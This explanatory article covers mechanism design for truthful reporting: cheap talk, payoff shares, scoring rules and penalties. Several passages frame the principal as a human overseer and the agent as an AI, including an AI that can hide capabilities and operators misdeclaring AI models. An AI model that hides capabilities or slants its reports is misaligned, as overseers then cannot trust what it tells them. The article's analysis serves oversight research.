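# Can incentives make an agent's reports trustworthy? Truthful reporting as a dominant strategy

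## The reporting problem and what "dominant" means

Truthful reporting is a topic in mechanism design, the branch of game theory that studies how to choose the rules of an interaction so that self-interested participants bring about a result the designer wants. One party, the principal, has a decision to make. Another party, the agent, knows something relevant to the decision and has a stake in it. For example, a division manager knows what a project will really cost and also wants it funded. The principal can ask the agent, but the agent may gain by distorting the answer. Mechanism designers ask whether payments, penalties or a promise about how the principal will use the answer can make telling the truth the agent's best reply, and when no such arrangement can.

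*Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, dates the field from Leonid Hurwicz's work in 1960. Hurwicz treated a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. In 1972 he added incentives to the theory by introducing the idea of incentive compatibility. In his prize lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) traces the motive for the field to Friedrich Hayek's 1945 complaint that economists had overlooked how markets and other institutions communicate information scattered among many people. The same tools now interest researchers studying cases where the principal is a human overseer and the agent is an AI system. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from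 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists several of them as ways to study what a strategic AI model would choose to reveal.

### The game

Chance determines the state of the world, the agent observes it and sends a message, and the principal reads the message and then acts. The state and the action determine the payoffs. The agent's type is all the private information that bears on its choice, including what it has seen, what it wants, and what it can do. In the simplest models, the principal already knows what the agent wants, so the type is just the state.

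Messages are cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending them and nobody can check them. Sobel (2007), in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, defines cheap talk by a single condition, that neither party's payoff depends on the message itself. The slides compare it with two alternatives. In signaling models, sending a message itself reduces the sender's payoff. In models of verifiable information, the state limits which messages the agent can send, in the extreme case to only the true one.

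Suppose a product is sound with probability 0.7 and flawed with probability 0.3. The principal can ship it or send it back for fixing. Shipping earns the principal 10 if the product is sound and loses the principal 20 if it is flawed, while fixing earns 0 either way. The agent has inspected the product and knows its condition. The agent privately gains 4 whenever the product ships.

Without a report, the principal expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 from shipping and 0 from fixing, so it ships. With honest reports, it ships only sound products and expects 0.7 × 10 = 7. Honest reports therefore raise the principal's expected payoff by 6 and lower the agent's by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, because the principal no longer ships flawed products.

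### Dominance and the weaker standards

A strategy is dominant if it is at least as good as any other, whatever the other players do. A mechanism is incentive compatible in dominant strategies if truthful reporting is dominant for every participant and every type. This was Hurwicz's original standard, and it is attractive because a participant doesn't need to predict what the others know, what they want or whether they are lying.

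The best-known mechanism that meets the standard, due to Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, is a way to decide whether a group should pay for something they will all share, such as a bridge. Each person reports what the bridge is worth to them, and the group builds it if the reports add up to more than the cost. If it builds, each person pays the cost minus the total that everyone else reported. Suppose the bridge costs 100 and the others report a total of 70. Your price is then 30, and your report affects only whether the group builds. It builds if you report more than 30, and you want it to build exactly when the bridge is worth more than 30 to you. Reporting truthfully is therefore your best choice, and this holds whatever the others report, true or false. However, the payments may not cover the cost. If the 70 came from a single neighbor and you report 40, you pay 30 and your neighbor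 pays 60, which leaves the group 10 short.

Dominance is hard to get. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences recounts that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that where money cannot offset gains and losses in this way, the only dominant-strategy mechanism in quite general environments is dictatorship, in which one participant always gets its favorite outcome. So theorists turned to less demanding standards.

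State-by-state incentive compatibility (economists say "ex post") requires honesty to be an agent's best choice under every possible combination of facts, provided the others report honestly. An agent that later learned all the facts would not regret having told the truth. If the others' private information affects the agent only through their reports, this condition is equivalent to dominance, because a lie from someone else looks the same as an honest report from someone with different private information. Equilibrium incentive compatibility is weaker. It requires honesty to be best only on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others, and again provided they are honest.

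Myerson gives a numerical example of the difference. A seller values an object at $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at $100 or $20, each with equal probability. Each knows only their own value. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a trade at the price halfway between them. A seller who values the object at $0 and says so gets $10 or $50 with equal probability, an average of $30. If that seller claims $80 instead, they get $90 half the time and no trade otherwise, an average of $45. The seller therefore does better by lying, so the plan fails by any standard of truthful reporting.

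Suppose the mediator changes the terms. If both traders report that they are eager (the seller at $0, the buyer at $100), they trade at $50. If only one does, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the eager one a profit of $20. The eager seller's expected profit is now $33.33 whether she lies or tells the truth, so honesty is an equilibrium. However, one time in twelve, a trade that would have benefited both sides does not happen. Honesty also stops being the seller's best choice if she learns before reporting that the buyer has admitted to $100, because the truth would then bring her $50 and a lie 5/6 × $80, or about $67. The plan is therefore incentive compatible in equilibrium but not state by state, and it depends on the mediator keeping each trader's report secret from the other.

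The tie at 33.33 raises the distinction between weak and strict incentive compatibility. A mechanism is weakly incentive compatible if telling the truth serves the agent at least as well as any lie, and strictly incentive compatible if it serves the agent better than every lie. Dominance is usually defined in the weak sense. The distinction matters a good deal to a principal that has to rely on the report, because an agent that is exactly indifferent will lie for any small reason the model left out.

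### The revelation principle

Mechanisms can use several rounds of questions, menus of contracts, auctions, or audits, and there are far too many to examine one by one. The revelation principle narrows the search to direct mechanisms, which simply ask each agent for its type. Any outcome that some mechanism produces in equilibrium can also be produced by a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

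To prove this, take any equilibrium of any mechanism, and let m(t) be the message that type t sends in it. In a new mechanism, each agent reports a type, and reporting t′ has the same effect as sending m(t′) did in the old one. If type t could gain by reporting t′, it could have gained in the old mechanism by sending m(t′) instead of m(t). But m(t) was already its best message, so it can't gain by lying. In effect, any lie an agent would have told in the old mechanism is built into the new one, and as Myerson puts it, nobody can gain by lying to himself. Gibbard gave the first version in 1973, and several researchers then independently extended it to games in which agents have only probabilistic beliefs about one another.

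The principle is mainly useful for proving that no scheme can achieve a given result, because it is enough to show that no direct mechanism with honest reports achieves it. Making reports honest in this way doesn't improve the outcome, since the honest mechanism reproduces the old mechanism's outcome, however bad. A principal that ignores all reports also has an incentive-compatible mechanism, because the agent has nothing to gain by lying, so the hard part is to get honest reports while also acting on them.

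The principle assumes that the designer can commit to the rule and that agents are free to send any report. If some reports are impossible for an agent to send, the argument has to be modified. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) gives a version for AI agents of unknown aims and abilities, which can hide a capability but not fake one. The principle also establishes only that an honest equilibrium exists. Other equilibria may exist too, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns, and the participants may end up in a worse one.

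### One agent, and a principal who fixes the reading

With a single agent and a principal committed to a fixed response rule, most of these standards are equivalent. The rule is part of the game and no other player has a choice to make, so truth is dominant exactly when it is optimal for every type. The state-by-state standard is also equivalent if the agent knows the state, but not if it has only partial information. For example, a forecaster who honestly gave rain a 70% chance, and whose pay depends on the weather, may well wish on a dry evening to have said 10%. With partial information, "optimal" means best on average given what the agent knew when it reported.

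Without the commitment, the principal becomes a player whose strategy is a way of reading messages. Truthful reporting is then dominant only if it is best against every reading, including perverse ones. Suppose, in the shipping case, that the agent has no private gain and shares the principal's payoffs entirely, but the principal reads "sound" as flawed and "flawed" as sound. An honest report then gets a sound product sent for fixing, for a payoff of 0 instead of 10, and a flawed one shipped, for −20 instead of 0. The agent does better by lying, even though its interests match the principal's.

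The same argument applies to any agent that cares what an uncommitted principal does. If a type strictly prefers one action to another, the principal could interpret messages so that the true message leads to the worse action and a false message to the better one, so truth cannot be dominant. The inverted reading is coherent, because an agent that always says the opposite of the truth and a principal that always reads it that way are in equilibrium, and information passes between them perfectly. Without commitment, the most one can ask is that honest reporting be an equilibrium.

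### What talk achieves without incentives

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard answer to how much the principal would learn with no payments, penalties or commitment. In the most commonly used version of the model, the state t is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the principal chooses a number a. The principal's loss is (a − t)², so it wants to match the state. The agent's loss is (a − t − b)², so it wants the action to exceed the state by a fixed amount b, its bias. For example, the agent could be a manager who always wants a budget slightly larger than the work warrants.

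Full honesty is not an equilibrium for any positive b. If the principal believed every number, an agent that saw 0.40 would report 0.40 + b and get exactly what it wanted. The principal would know this and stop believing the reports. In every equilibrium, the agent in effect divides the range of states into intervals and reveals only which interval the state lies in. The principal acts at that interval's midpoint.

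The agent's bias b determines the intervals. At a cut point c between two neighboring intervals, the agent must be indifferent between the two resulting actions. Otherwise it would report the wrong interval in some states near c. With quadratic losses, indifference means that the agent's ideal action, c + b, lies halfway between the midpoints of the two intervals, so each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which uses the model to test language models, gives the length of the first interval as (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N when N intervals fill the range from 0 to 1. That length must be positive, so an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. For N = 2 the condition is b < 1/4, so an agent with a larger bias can convey nothing.

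When b = 0.05, three intervals are possible because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6 is less than 1, but four are not because 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2 is greater than 1. The first interval has length 0.4/3 = 2/15, and each later interval is 4b = 3/15 longer than the one before it.

| State lies between | Length of interval | Principal's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2/15 | 2/15 | 1/15 (0.07) |
| 2/15 and 7/15 | 5/15 | 3/10 (0.30) |
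| 7/15 and 1 | 8/15 | 11/15 (0.73) |

The agent is always tempted to exaggerate upward, so a low report runs against its interest. Low reports are therefore precise, and the principal can take them nearly at face value. A high report is vague, since "high" covers more than half of all states.

The principal's average squared error in this equilibrium is about 0.016, against 0.083 if it heard nothing, so even a biased agent's report removes about four fifths of the uncertainty. The agent's own average loss is about 0.018. If the principal could rely on the agent to be fully honest, the agent would lose only b² = 0.0025. Both would gain if the agent could commit to telling the truth, but it can't, because exaggerating always looks better to the agent when it reports.

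With b = 0.05 there is also a coarser equilibrium with a single cut at 0.4, and there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the agent's messages carry no information and the principal ignores them. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that before the agent learns the state both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that if they coordinate on it, the principal does better as the two parties' preferences grow closer. The existence result still holds, but Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in its original proof and supplied a correct version in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

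Commitment can make truthful reporting optimal even without payments. If the principal commits to act at the reported number plus 0.05, an agent that sees 0.40 and reports it gets 0.45, its ideal. The same holds in every other state, so truthful reporting is strictly optimal for every type. The principal is always off by 0.05, for a loss of 0.0025, less than a sixth of its loss under plain talk. But on hearing 0.40 the principal would rather act at 0.40, and if the agent expects it to do so, truthful reporting is no longer optimal. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) study two kinds of third party: an arbitrator, whose recommendation both sides commit to follow, and a mediator, whose recommendation is not binding. They find that direct talk does as well as mediation only when the conflict between the parties is small.

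### The shipping case without later checks

The reporting problem is worse in the shipping case than in the budget case. Sobel notes that cheap talk can be informative only if different types of agent want different actions. Otherwise they all send whichever message brings the action they all want. The budget manager meets this condition, since a manager who sees a low state wants a lower budget than one who sees a high state. The agent that inspects the product does not, because it gains 4 from shipping whether the product is sound or flawed. It will always call the product sound, so the principal will learn nothing, ship, and expect a payoff of 1.

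Commitment alone does not help the principal here. If a direct mechanism without payments ships the product with probability p after the report "sound" and probability q after "flawed", an agent with a sound product is honest only if 4p is at least 4q, and an agent with a flawed product is honest only if 4q is at least 4p. Honesty in both cases therefore requires p to equal q, so the report makes no difference and the principal's expected payoff is at most 1. By the revelation principle, no other procedure without payments or later checks does better.

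Suppose the principal pays the agent 4 whenever it reports a flaw, and sends the product back for fixing. The agent now receives 4 whichever report it makes, so honesty is weakly optimal for both types. If the agent does report honestly, the principal expects 7 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8. But this scheme depends on the payment exactly equaling the agent's private gain from shipping. If that gain is 4.50, the agent will call every product sound. If it is 3.50, the agent will call every product flawed, and the principal will pay 4 each time and send back products that mostly did not need fixing.

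Changing the payments doesn't solve this problem. An agent with a sound product and an agent with a flawed one rank every combination of decision and payment in the same order, so both prefer the same reports. As long as the agent's reward depends only on its report and the principal's decision, the principal can at most make the agent indifferent between honesty and lying. To make honesty strictly better, the principal has to make the agent's payoff depend on whether the product was actually sound.

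## The case for giving the agent a share of the payoff

Giving the agent a fixed share of whatever the principal earns or loses is the simplest way to make the agent's payoff depend on the product's real condition. Companies do something like this when they pay managers in stock. The principal doesn't have to anticipate particular lies or check particular statements, because an agent that bears enough of the harm from a bad decision has no reason to cause one through deception.

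### How large the share must be

Suppose a lie would bring the agent a private gain G and lower the principal's payoff by L, compared with the truth. If the agent holds a share s of the principal's payoff, the lie also lowers the agent's payoff by s × L. The agent has no reason to lie if s × L is at least G, so the share must be at least G/L for every lie the agent could tell. This assumes that every loss eventually becomes known and that the agent shares in losses as well as gains.

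In the shipping case, when the agent calls a flawed product sound, it gains 4 and the principal loses 20. A share of 4/20 = 0.2 is therefore enough to remove the incentive to lie. At exactly 0.2, an agent with a flawed product is indifferent between lying and reporting honestly, and any larger share makes honesty strictly better. An agent with a sound product also does better by being honest, since it gets 4 + 2 = 6 from an honest report and nothing from a false one. The principal now ships only sound products and expects 7, of which it gives the agent 1.4 and keeps 5.6. Without a trustworthy report it would expect 1. The agent expects 2.8 from its private interest plus 1.4 from its share, or 4.2, slightly more than the 4 it gets when every product ships.

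Paying the agent a flat 4 for each reported flaw would leave the principal with slightly more (5.8), but only if the agent's private gain is exactly 4. A share of 0.2 works for any private gain from 0 to 4. It also requires only a credible promise to pay. The principal doesn't have to promise anything about the decision, because it keeps 80% of every gain and loss and so still wants to ship sound products and fix flawed ones.

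The agent's share has to grow with its private gain from shipping. If that gain were 12, the share would have to be 0.6, which would leave the principal 2.8. If the gain were above about 17, the principal would do better to ignore the agent and ship everything. Above 20, even giving the agent the entire payoff would not keep it honest.

Lies that cost the principal little are also hard to prevent. Suppose the inspection leaves the agent 60% sure that the product is flawed. Shipping it would then cost the principal 8 on average (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20), and preventing the lie takes a share of 4/8 = 0.5. If the agent is 40% sure, shipping costs the principal only 2 on average, and the agent would have to bear twice the entire loss. A payoff split therefore prevents clearly bad decisions more easily than it prevents slanted advice on close calls, although such advice does less damage.

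In Crawford and Sobel's budget model, the agent can shade its report by as little as it likes, so no share produces full honesty. An agent with bias b that bears a share s of the principal's loss wants to minimize (a − t − b)² + s(a − t)². Its ideal action is t + b/(1 + s), so the share reduces its bias from b to b/(1 + s). With b = 0.05, a share of one quarter reduces the bias to 0.04, which is just low enough for an equilibrium with four intervals instead of three. Even as s approaches 1, half of the original bias remains.

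### Selling shares to an expert

Some experts, such as an outside consultant advising on which product to develop, have no private interest in the decision. Any positive share of the payoff gives such an expert a reason to recommend the best option. But the principal may also want a forecast of how well that option is likely to turn out. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which payments can elicit both the recommendation and the forecast.

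In one model, an expert recommends an action to a principal and forecasts its outcome. The principal follows the recommendation, observes the outcome, and pays the expert according to the forecast and the outcome. Nobody learns what the rejected actions would have led to, so the payment cannot depend on that. A payment rule is proper if no report has a higher expected payment than an honest one, whatever the expert believes.

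An expert who is paid only for accurate forecasts may recommend the wrong action when its advice affects what happens. A proper scoring rule is a payment whose expected value is highest when the forecaster states its real belief, and it works well when the forecaster has no influence over events. One standard example, the quadratic score, pays twice the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that a product is sound. Shipping it has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 for the principal, and an honest forecast of the result has an expected score of 0.68. Fixing the product is worth 0 for certain, so the expert can forecast that result perfectly and score 1. An expert paid only for accuracy will therefore recommend fixing, even though shipping is better for the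 principal.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no proper rule can avoid this problem. A proper rule can strictly reward the expert for honestly reporting only one fact about the recommended action's outcome, which is its expected payoff to the principal. If a rule paid an honest expert more for one of two equally valuable prospects, the expert would still recommend that prospect if it were slightly worse for the principal, so the rule would not be proper.

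They also prove that, apart from some edge cases, the expert's payment must be a straight-line function of the principal's payoff, with a slope of zero or more. The slope and the constant may depend on the expected payoff the expert reported. In effect, the expert buys some number of shares in the project for a total price set in advance.

For example, suppose an expert who reports an expected payoff of m receives m percent of the project and pays m²/200 for it. If the expert believes the project is worth 10, an honest report buys a 10% share, worth 1, for 0.50, so the expected profit is 0.50. Reporting 20 would buy a 20% share, worth 2, for 2, leaving no profit. Reporting 5 would bring a profit of 0.375. Each additional percent costs more than the last, so the expert buys until the next percent costs what the expert thinks it is worth, and the size of the share therefore reveals the expert's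 estimate. An honest expert's profit also rises with the value of the project, so the expert wants to recommend the best one. Giving the expert a fixed share for free is a special case that elicits the best recommendation but reveals nothing about its value.

To set these payments, the principal only has to recognize how good the result was, so it doesn't need to write down its goals in advance.

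Similar limits apply when the principal consults several experts and can't rule out in advance what any of them might know. No expert may profit when the project fails, so the principal can't let them bet against it, as traders in an ordinary market can. The principal also can't pay experts according to how much they changed its mind. A strict version of the scheme pays a positive expected amount even to an expert whose information turns out to be useless.

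The principal can learn more if it is willing to act at random. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) studies a principal that asks an expert for a forecast for every action and gives each action some chance of being chosen. If the principal takes an action only 1% of the time, it multiplies the payment for that action's forecast by 100, so the expert cares about the forecast as much as if the principal were sure to take that action. But the principal must then sometimes take an action it believes is bad.

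### Paying for research

The results on proper rules hold however small the share is. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* that a trillionth of the profit would be enough. The share has to be larger when the expert has a private interest in the decision or must spend resources to find anything out.

Their paper deals with the cost of research. The principal doesn't know what information is available or what it costs, and can't observe the expert's effort. The principal wants to limit its regret, which is the gap between what it gets and what it could have gotten if it controlled the expert and knew everything the expert knows about the available research.

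Suppose there is one expert and the best available information is worth 100 to the principal. If the expert's share is 0.3 and the information is free, the principal gives away 30 unnecessarily. If the information costs 31, the expert won't buy it, and the principal misses out on the 69 it could have gained. A larger share increases the first kind of regret and reduces the second. Their worst cases are equal at a share of one half, where regret is at most 50. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no payment rule of any form has a lower worst-case regret, and that this equal split is the only rule that does as well.

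With n experts, the best contract gives each of them 1/(n + 1) of the profit, and the worst-case regret rises to n/(n + 1) of the information's value. Three experts would each get a quarter of the profit, and regret could reach 75% of the information's value. Even this weak guarantee holds only if the experts settle on an equilibrium that is good for the principal. If each expert's findings are useless without the others', there is also an equilibrium in which nobody does any research.

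The guarantee is weak largely because the principal doesn't know which experts can contribute anything. If it knows that they can all get the same information at the same cost, and a further assumption about how pieces of information combine holds, the worst-case regret for three experts falls to about 65%. The best contract then gives them about 35%, 18% and 12% of the profit, even though the principal can't tell them apart. The principal can also offer a smaller share if it knows that research costs little relative to its value.

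*Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (Braverman and Oshri, 2018) shows that competition between experts can improve on this. In its auction, experts bid a fee for the right to receive the principal's entire gain from the information, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Because the winner receives the entire gain, it weighs the costs and benefits of research exactly as the principal would. Bidding and reporting honestly is a dominant strategy. If the best expert could produce 60 after research costs and the second-best 45, the principal expects 45 and the winner 15. However, the principal gets only one expert's information, and the winner may lose money.

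### When the agent's options are unknown

A principal that sets a share by calculating G/L for each lie has to know what lies are possible. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) studies a principal that knows only some of the agent's options and judges each contract by its worst possible result. The agent chooses an action that the principal can't observe, and the principal pays according to the output it produces. Both care only about the average money they receive, and the agent's pay can never fall below zero. The main theorem is that no contract has a better worst case than the best linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed fraction of output. Carroll models effort rather than reporting, but choosing what to investigate and what to say can also be treated as an action, and he applied the method to experts in a companion paper.

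Suppose the only action the principal knows about produces 100 for certain and costs the agent 25. If the agent gets half of the output, it nets 50 − 25 = 25 from this action, so it will prefer an unknown action only if that action pays it at least 25 on average. Because the output is split equally, the principal also gets at least 25 on average. In general, a share α guarantees the principal (1 − α)/α times the most the agent can earn, after costs, from the known actions. With one known action, the best share is the square root of the ratio of its cost to its expected output, here √(25/100) = 1/2. A share of 0.3 would guarantee only about 11.7, and a share of 0.8 only 13.75.

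Suppose the principal instead pays the square of the output divided by 200, which also comes to 50 when the output is 100. If the agent has a costless gamble that produces 200 with probability 0.13 and otherwise nothing, it expects 0.13 × 200 = 26 from the gamble and only 25 from the known action. The agent will gamble, and the principal will get nothing, because the agent is paid the entire 200 if the gamble succeeds.

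Carroll's proof generalizes this. He plots any contract as a curve of pay against output and finds the point the agent might choose that is worst for the principal. He draws a straight line that touches the curve's outer edge there and lies on or above the curve everywhere. A contract that follows the line pays the agent at least as much at every output, so the agent's minimum expected pay doesn't fall, and the principal's guarantee is at least as good. Removing any fixed payment then improves the principal's result without changing the agent's choices.

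Later work has extended the theorem and limited its scope. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) gives a version in which the principal knows each action's cost and average result but not how much the results vary, and linear contracts again give the best worst-case guarantee. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, find that the principal can get a better guarantee by choosing its contract at random, and that the improvement can be arbitrarily large. But every contract in the optimal lottery is still linear.

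The case for linear contracts is much weaker when the principal knows more about the agent. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (2022) shows that linear contracts are close to optimal when the principal is uncertain enough about the agent's cost of effort. If the principal knows that cost, these contracts can fall short of the best contract by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of possible actions.

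Private gains also limit Carroll's guarantee, and a private gain is the usual reason to lie in a report. If some unknown action might bring the agent a private benefit of 10, the agent might choose it for expected pay of only 15, so the half share guarantees the principal 15 instead of 25. If the private benefit might reach 75, the entire surplus from the known action, no contract guarantees the principal anything. Carroll says his model is therefore unsuitable where, for example, the agent might be able to steal all the output.

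### Agents that cannot bear the loss

The 0.2 share in the shipping case works only if the agent would pay 4 after a flawed product shipped. An honest agent never has to pay, because it sends flawed products back and the principal's payoff is then 0. But an agent with no money can't be made to pay, so it will call every product sound.

The principal can solve this by adding a fixed payment of 4, which gives the agent something to lose. The agent then receives 6 when a sound product ships, 4 when the principal fixes the product, and 0 when a flawed product ships. The incentives are the same as before, but the scheme now costs the principal 5.4 on average and leaves it 1.6, only 0.6 more than it would expect with no report.

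A more selective payment can be much cheaper if the principal can observe more. *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting* (Shao and Fang, 2025) studies agents that must work to discover the truth and whose pay can't be negative. If the principal eventually learns the true state and knows the agent's cost of effort, the best contract pays only for reports that match the truth. In the shipping case, if repairing a product reveals whether it was flawed, the principal could pay slightly more than 4 for each confirmed flaw and nothing otherwise. That would leave the principal almost 5.8, and the agent would not need any money of its own. A payoff share requires the principal to observe only its own payoff.

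If the agent is wealthy, the principal can do well by selling it the project. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022) note in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* that without a floor on the agent's pay, the principal can often pay nothing on average and transfer all the risk to the agent. In the shipping case, an agent that owned the whole payoff would expect 0.7 × (10 + 4) = 9.8. It could pay 5.8 for the project before inspecting the product and still expect the 4 it would have had anyway. The principal would then have 5.8 for certain, but the agent would lose 5.8 whenever the product was flawed.

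An agent that dislikes risk would pay less than 5.8 for that gamble. Compensating it for the risk quickly becomes expensive as its share grows, because doubling the share quadruples the variance of its pay. Risk aversion can also distort the agent's advice. Suppose the agent values money by its square root and must choose between a project worth 40 for certain and one with an equal chance of 100 or nothing. The second is better for a principal that cares about averages, but the agent will recommend the first whatever the size of its share, because √40 is about 6.3 and half of √100 is only 5.

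Carroll notes that his result can be adapted to this case if the principal knows how the agent values money. The contract then has to be linear in the two parties' utilities instead of in money. Here, that means paying the agent in proportion to the square of the project's payoff. But if the principal is wrong and the agent is indifferent to risk, this contract rewards reckless gambles.

The condition s × L ≥ G also assumes that the agent values a unit of the shared payoff as much as a unit of its private gain. If it values the shared payoff half as much, the share in the shipping case has to be 0.4 instead of 0.2. At a tenth as much, the agent would need twice the entire payoff, and if it doesn't value the payoff at all, no share will work. Money usually works for people because they can spend it on almost anything they want. There is no similar reason to expect an AI system to want money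 or a share of its overseer's success. A developer can train a system with rewards that track the overseer's payoff, but the theorems on payoff shares assume that the agent already wants what it is paid. They don't show that training would produce such an agent.

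## The case for penalizing lies

A principal that offers the agent a share of the payoff gives up part of its profits even when the agent would have been honest anyway, and the share deters a lie only in proportion to the damage the lie does. A penalty avoids both problems. The principal can make it large even for a lie that does little harm, and an honest agent ideally never incurs it. But to impose it, the principal needs evidence that a particular report was false.

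### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a lie brings the agent a private gain G, and the principal detects it with probability d and then imposes a penalty P. The lie is worth G − dP to the agent on average and the truth is worth 0, so the agent has no reason to lie if P is at least G/d. In the shipping case, G is 4. If the principal traces one shipped flaw in five back to a false report, the penalty must be at least 4/0.2 = 20.

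A smaller penalty is enough if detection also cancels the gain, for example because an inspector finds the flaw before the product ships. The agent then keeps G only when the lie goes unnoticed, so the lie is worth (1 − d)G − dP and the smallest sufficient penalty is G(1 − d)/d, or 16 in this case. The reduction is always G, so it matters only when detection is fairly likely. It lowers the penalty from 8 to 4 if the principal detects half of all lies, but only from 400 to 396 if the principal detects one in a hundred.

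Detection without a penalty may not help the principal at all. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Ederer and Min, 2022) studies an agent that commits to a reporting policy in advance and faces no consequence for a detected lie except that the principal learns the truth. Suppose that half of all products are sound, and that the principal ships a product only if the report makes it at least two-thirds sure that the product is sound. The agent's best policy is to call every sound product sound, along with as many flawed ones as it can while the principal is still willing to ship. With no detection, it can get half of the flawed products shipped. If the principal detects 20% of lies, the agent lies about 62.5% of the flawed products instead, and just as many are shipped. Neither party's payoff changes until the detection probability passes 50%, when the agent is already lying about every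 flawed product.

### When honest reports look like lies

Evidence of lying is rarely perfect. Suppose the principal's checks also wrongly flag a sound product with probability f. An agent with a sound product then expects 4 − fP from reporting it honestly and 0 from calling it flawed, so it will be honest only if P is at most 4/f. The penalty must therefore be between 4/d and 4/f, which is possible only if d is at least f. With d = 0.2 and f = 0.05, the range is 20 to 80. Below 20 the agent calls every product sound, and above 80 it calls every product flawed, so the principal ships nothing.

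At either end of the range, one type of agent is indifferent between honesty and lying. A penalty of 32 gives the most protection against small errors in these numbers, because lying then lowers each type's average payoff by 2.4. Honest agents also sometimes incur the penalty because of false alarms. At a penalty of 20, an agent with a sound product loses 1 on average and keeps 3. The principal receives the amount lost if the penalty is a fine, but no one receives it if the penalty is a suspension.

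A larger penalty is risky when the principal is unsure of the agent's private gain. A penalty of 20 works for gains from 1 to 4, but a penalty of 40 works for gains from 2 to 8 and so fails for gains below 2. The principal can widen the range by paying the agent a small bonus for each product it calls sound, one that just covers the expected cost of false alarms. A penalty of about 26.7 with a bonus of 1.33 works for any gain from 0 to 4, as the 20% payoff share did. In general, this scheme needs a penalty of at least G/(d − f), which becomes very large when the checks barely distinguish liars from honest agents.

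The agent may not have that much to lose, or the law may limit what the principal can take. If the penalty can't exceed 10, the principal has to detect at least 40% of lies about flawed products. At 20%, the expected penalty is only 2, and the agent still gains 2 by lying. Giving the agent another 10 that it could forfeit would cost more than the 6 that honest reports are worth. A principal that will deal with the agent again can threaten to end the relationship, which in effect raises the maximum penalty.

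The principal can also combine a capped penalty with a reward for bad news, say 2.50 for each reported flaw. An agent with a flawed product then gets 2.50 from the truth and 4 − 2 = 2 from a lie. An agent with a sound product gets 4 − 0.5 = 3.50 from the truth and 2.50 from a lie. Both strictly prefer honesty, which no payment based on the report and the decision alone could achieve. The rewards cost the principal only 0.75 on average.

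### The smallest penalties for many possible lies

With more than two types, several may gain from the same false report, by different amounts and with different chances of getting caught. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, works out the smallest penalties that deter them all. The agent here is a company that operates AI systems and buys insurance against the damage they may do. It declares which AI model it is running, and the insurer charges more for the actions of less reliable models. Later the insurer compares the system's record with what it would expect from the declared model, and imposes a penalty if the record doesn't fit.

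The insurer doesn't know which operator it is facing, so it attaches a penalty to each declaration. For each type that might make a given declaration falsely, Chen divides the type's gain by its detection probability. The largest result is the smallest penalty that deters all of these types. Truthful declaration is weakly dominant if and only if every declaration's penalty is at least this large. The proof applies the condition dP ≥ G to each pair of true type and false declaration.

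In Chen's example, an AI system issues $1,000 in refunds. The insurer charges 50% of that amount for a reliable model and 70% for an unreliable one, so an operator that misdeclares an unreliable model saves $200. If the insurer detects this lie 30% of the time, the penalty must be at least $200/0.3, or about $667. If the operator of a third model would save only $50 by the same lie but would be caught just 5% of the time, the penalty would have to rise to $1,000, even though the gain is smaller. A discount on the upfront premium also raises the required penalty. If declaring the reliable model also saves the first operator $100 in premium, its gain is $300 and the required penalty is again $1,000.

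The theorem assumes that the insurer has some chance of detecting every profitable lie, and Chen proves that this assumption is necessary. If the detection probability is 0 and the gain is positive, the condition becomes 0 × P ≥ G, which no finite penalty satisfies. The insurer then has to find a better test, remove the tempting declaration from the menu, or accept that some operators will lie. A better test is not always available, because some lies leave no evidence.

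The theorem also assumes that the insurer never penalizes a truthful operator. This is a strong assumption when the evidence is failure rates, since a reliable model can fail often by chance. If truthful operators are sometimes penalized, each penalty has a maximum as well as a minimum, and the theorem does not guarantee that the minimum is below the maximum.

Penalties can also drive an agent toward output that nobody can check. Chen reports that in one set of test runs, the model Kimi-K2.5 produced invalid instructions about 36% of the time. The insurer's software couldn't price those actions because it couldn't read them. If the contract charges nothing for unreadable instructions, an operator facing high charges may prefer a model that often produces them. A fee for each unreadable instruction removes that incentive.

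### Paying to check a report

So far the detection probability has been fixed, but the principal can often raise it by spending money. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies agents whose income is private unless someone pays to verify it. The model could explain why so many firms raise money through simple debt instead of contracts whose payments depend on how well the firm does.

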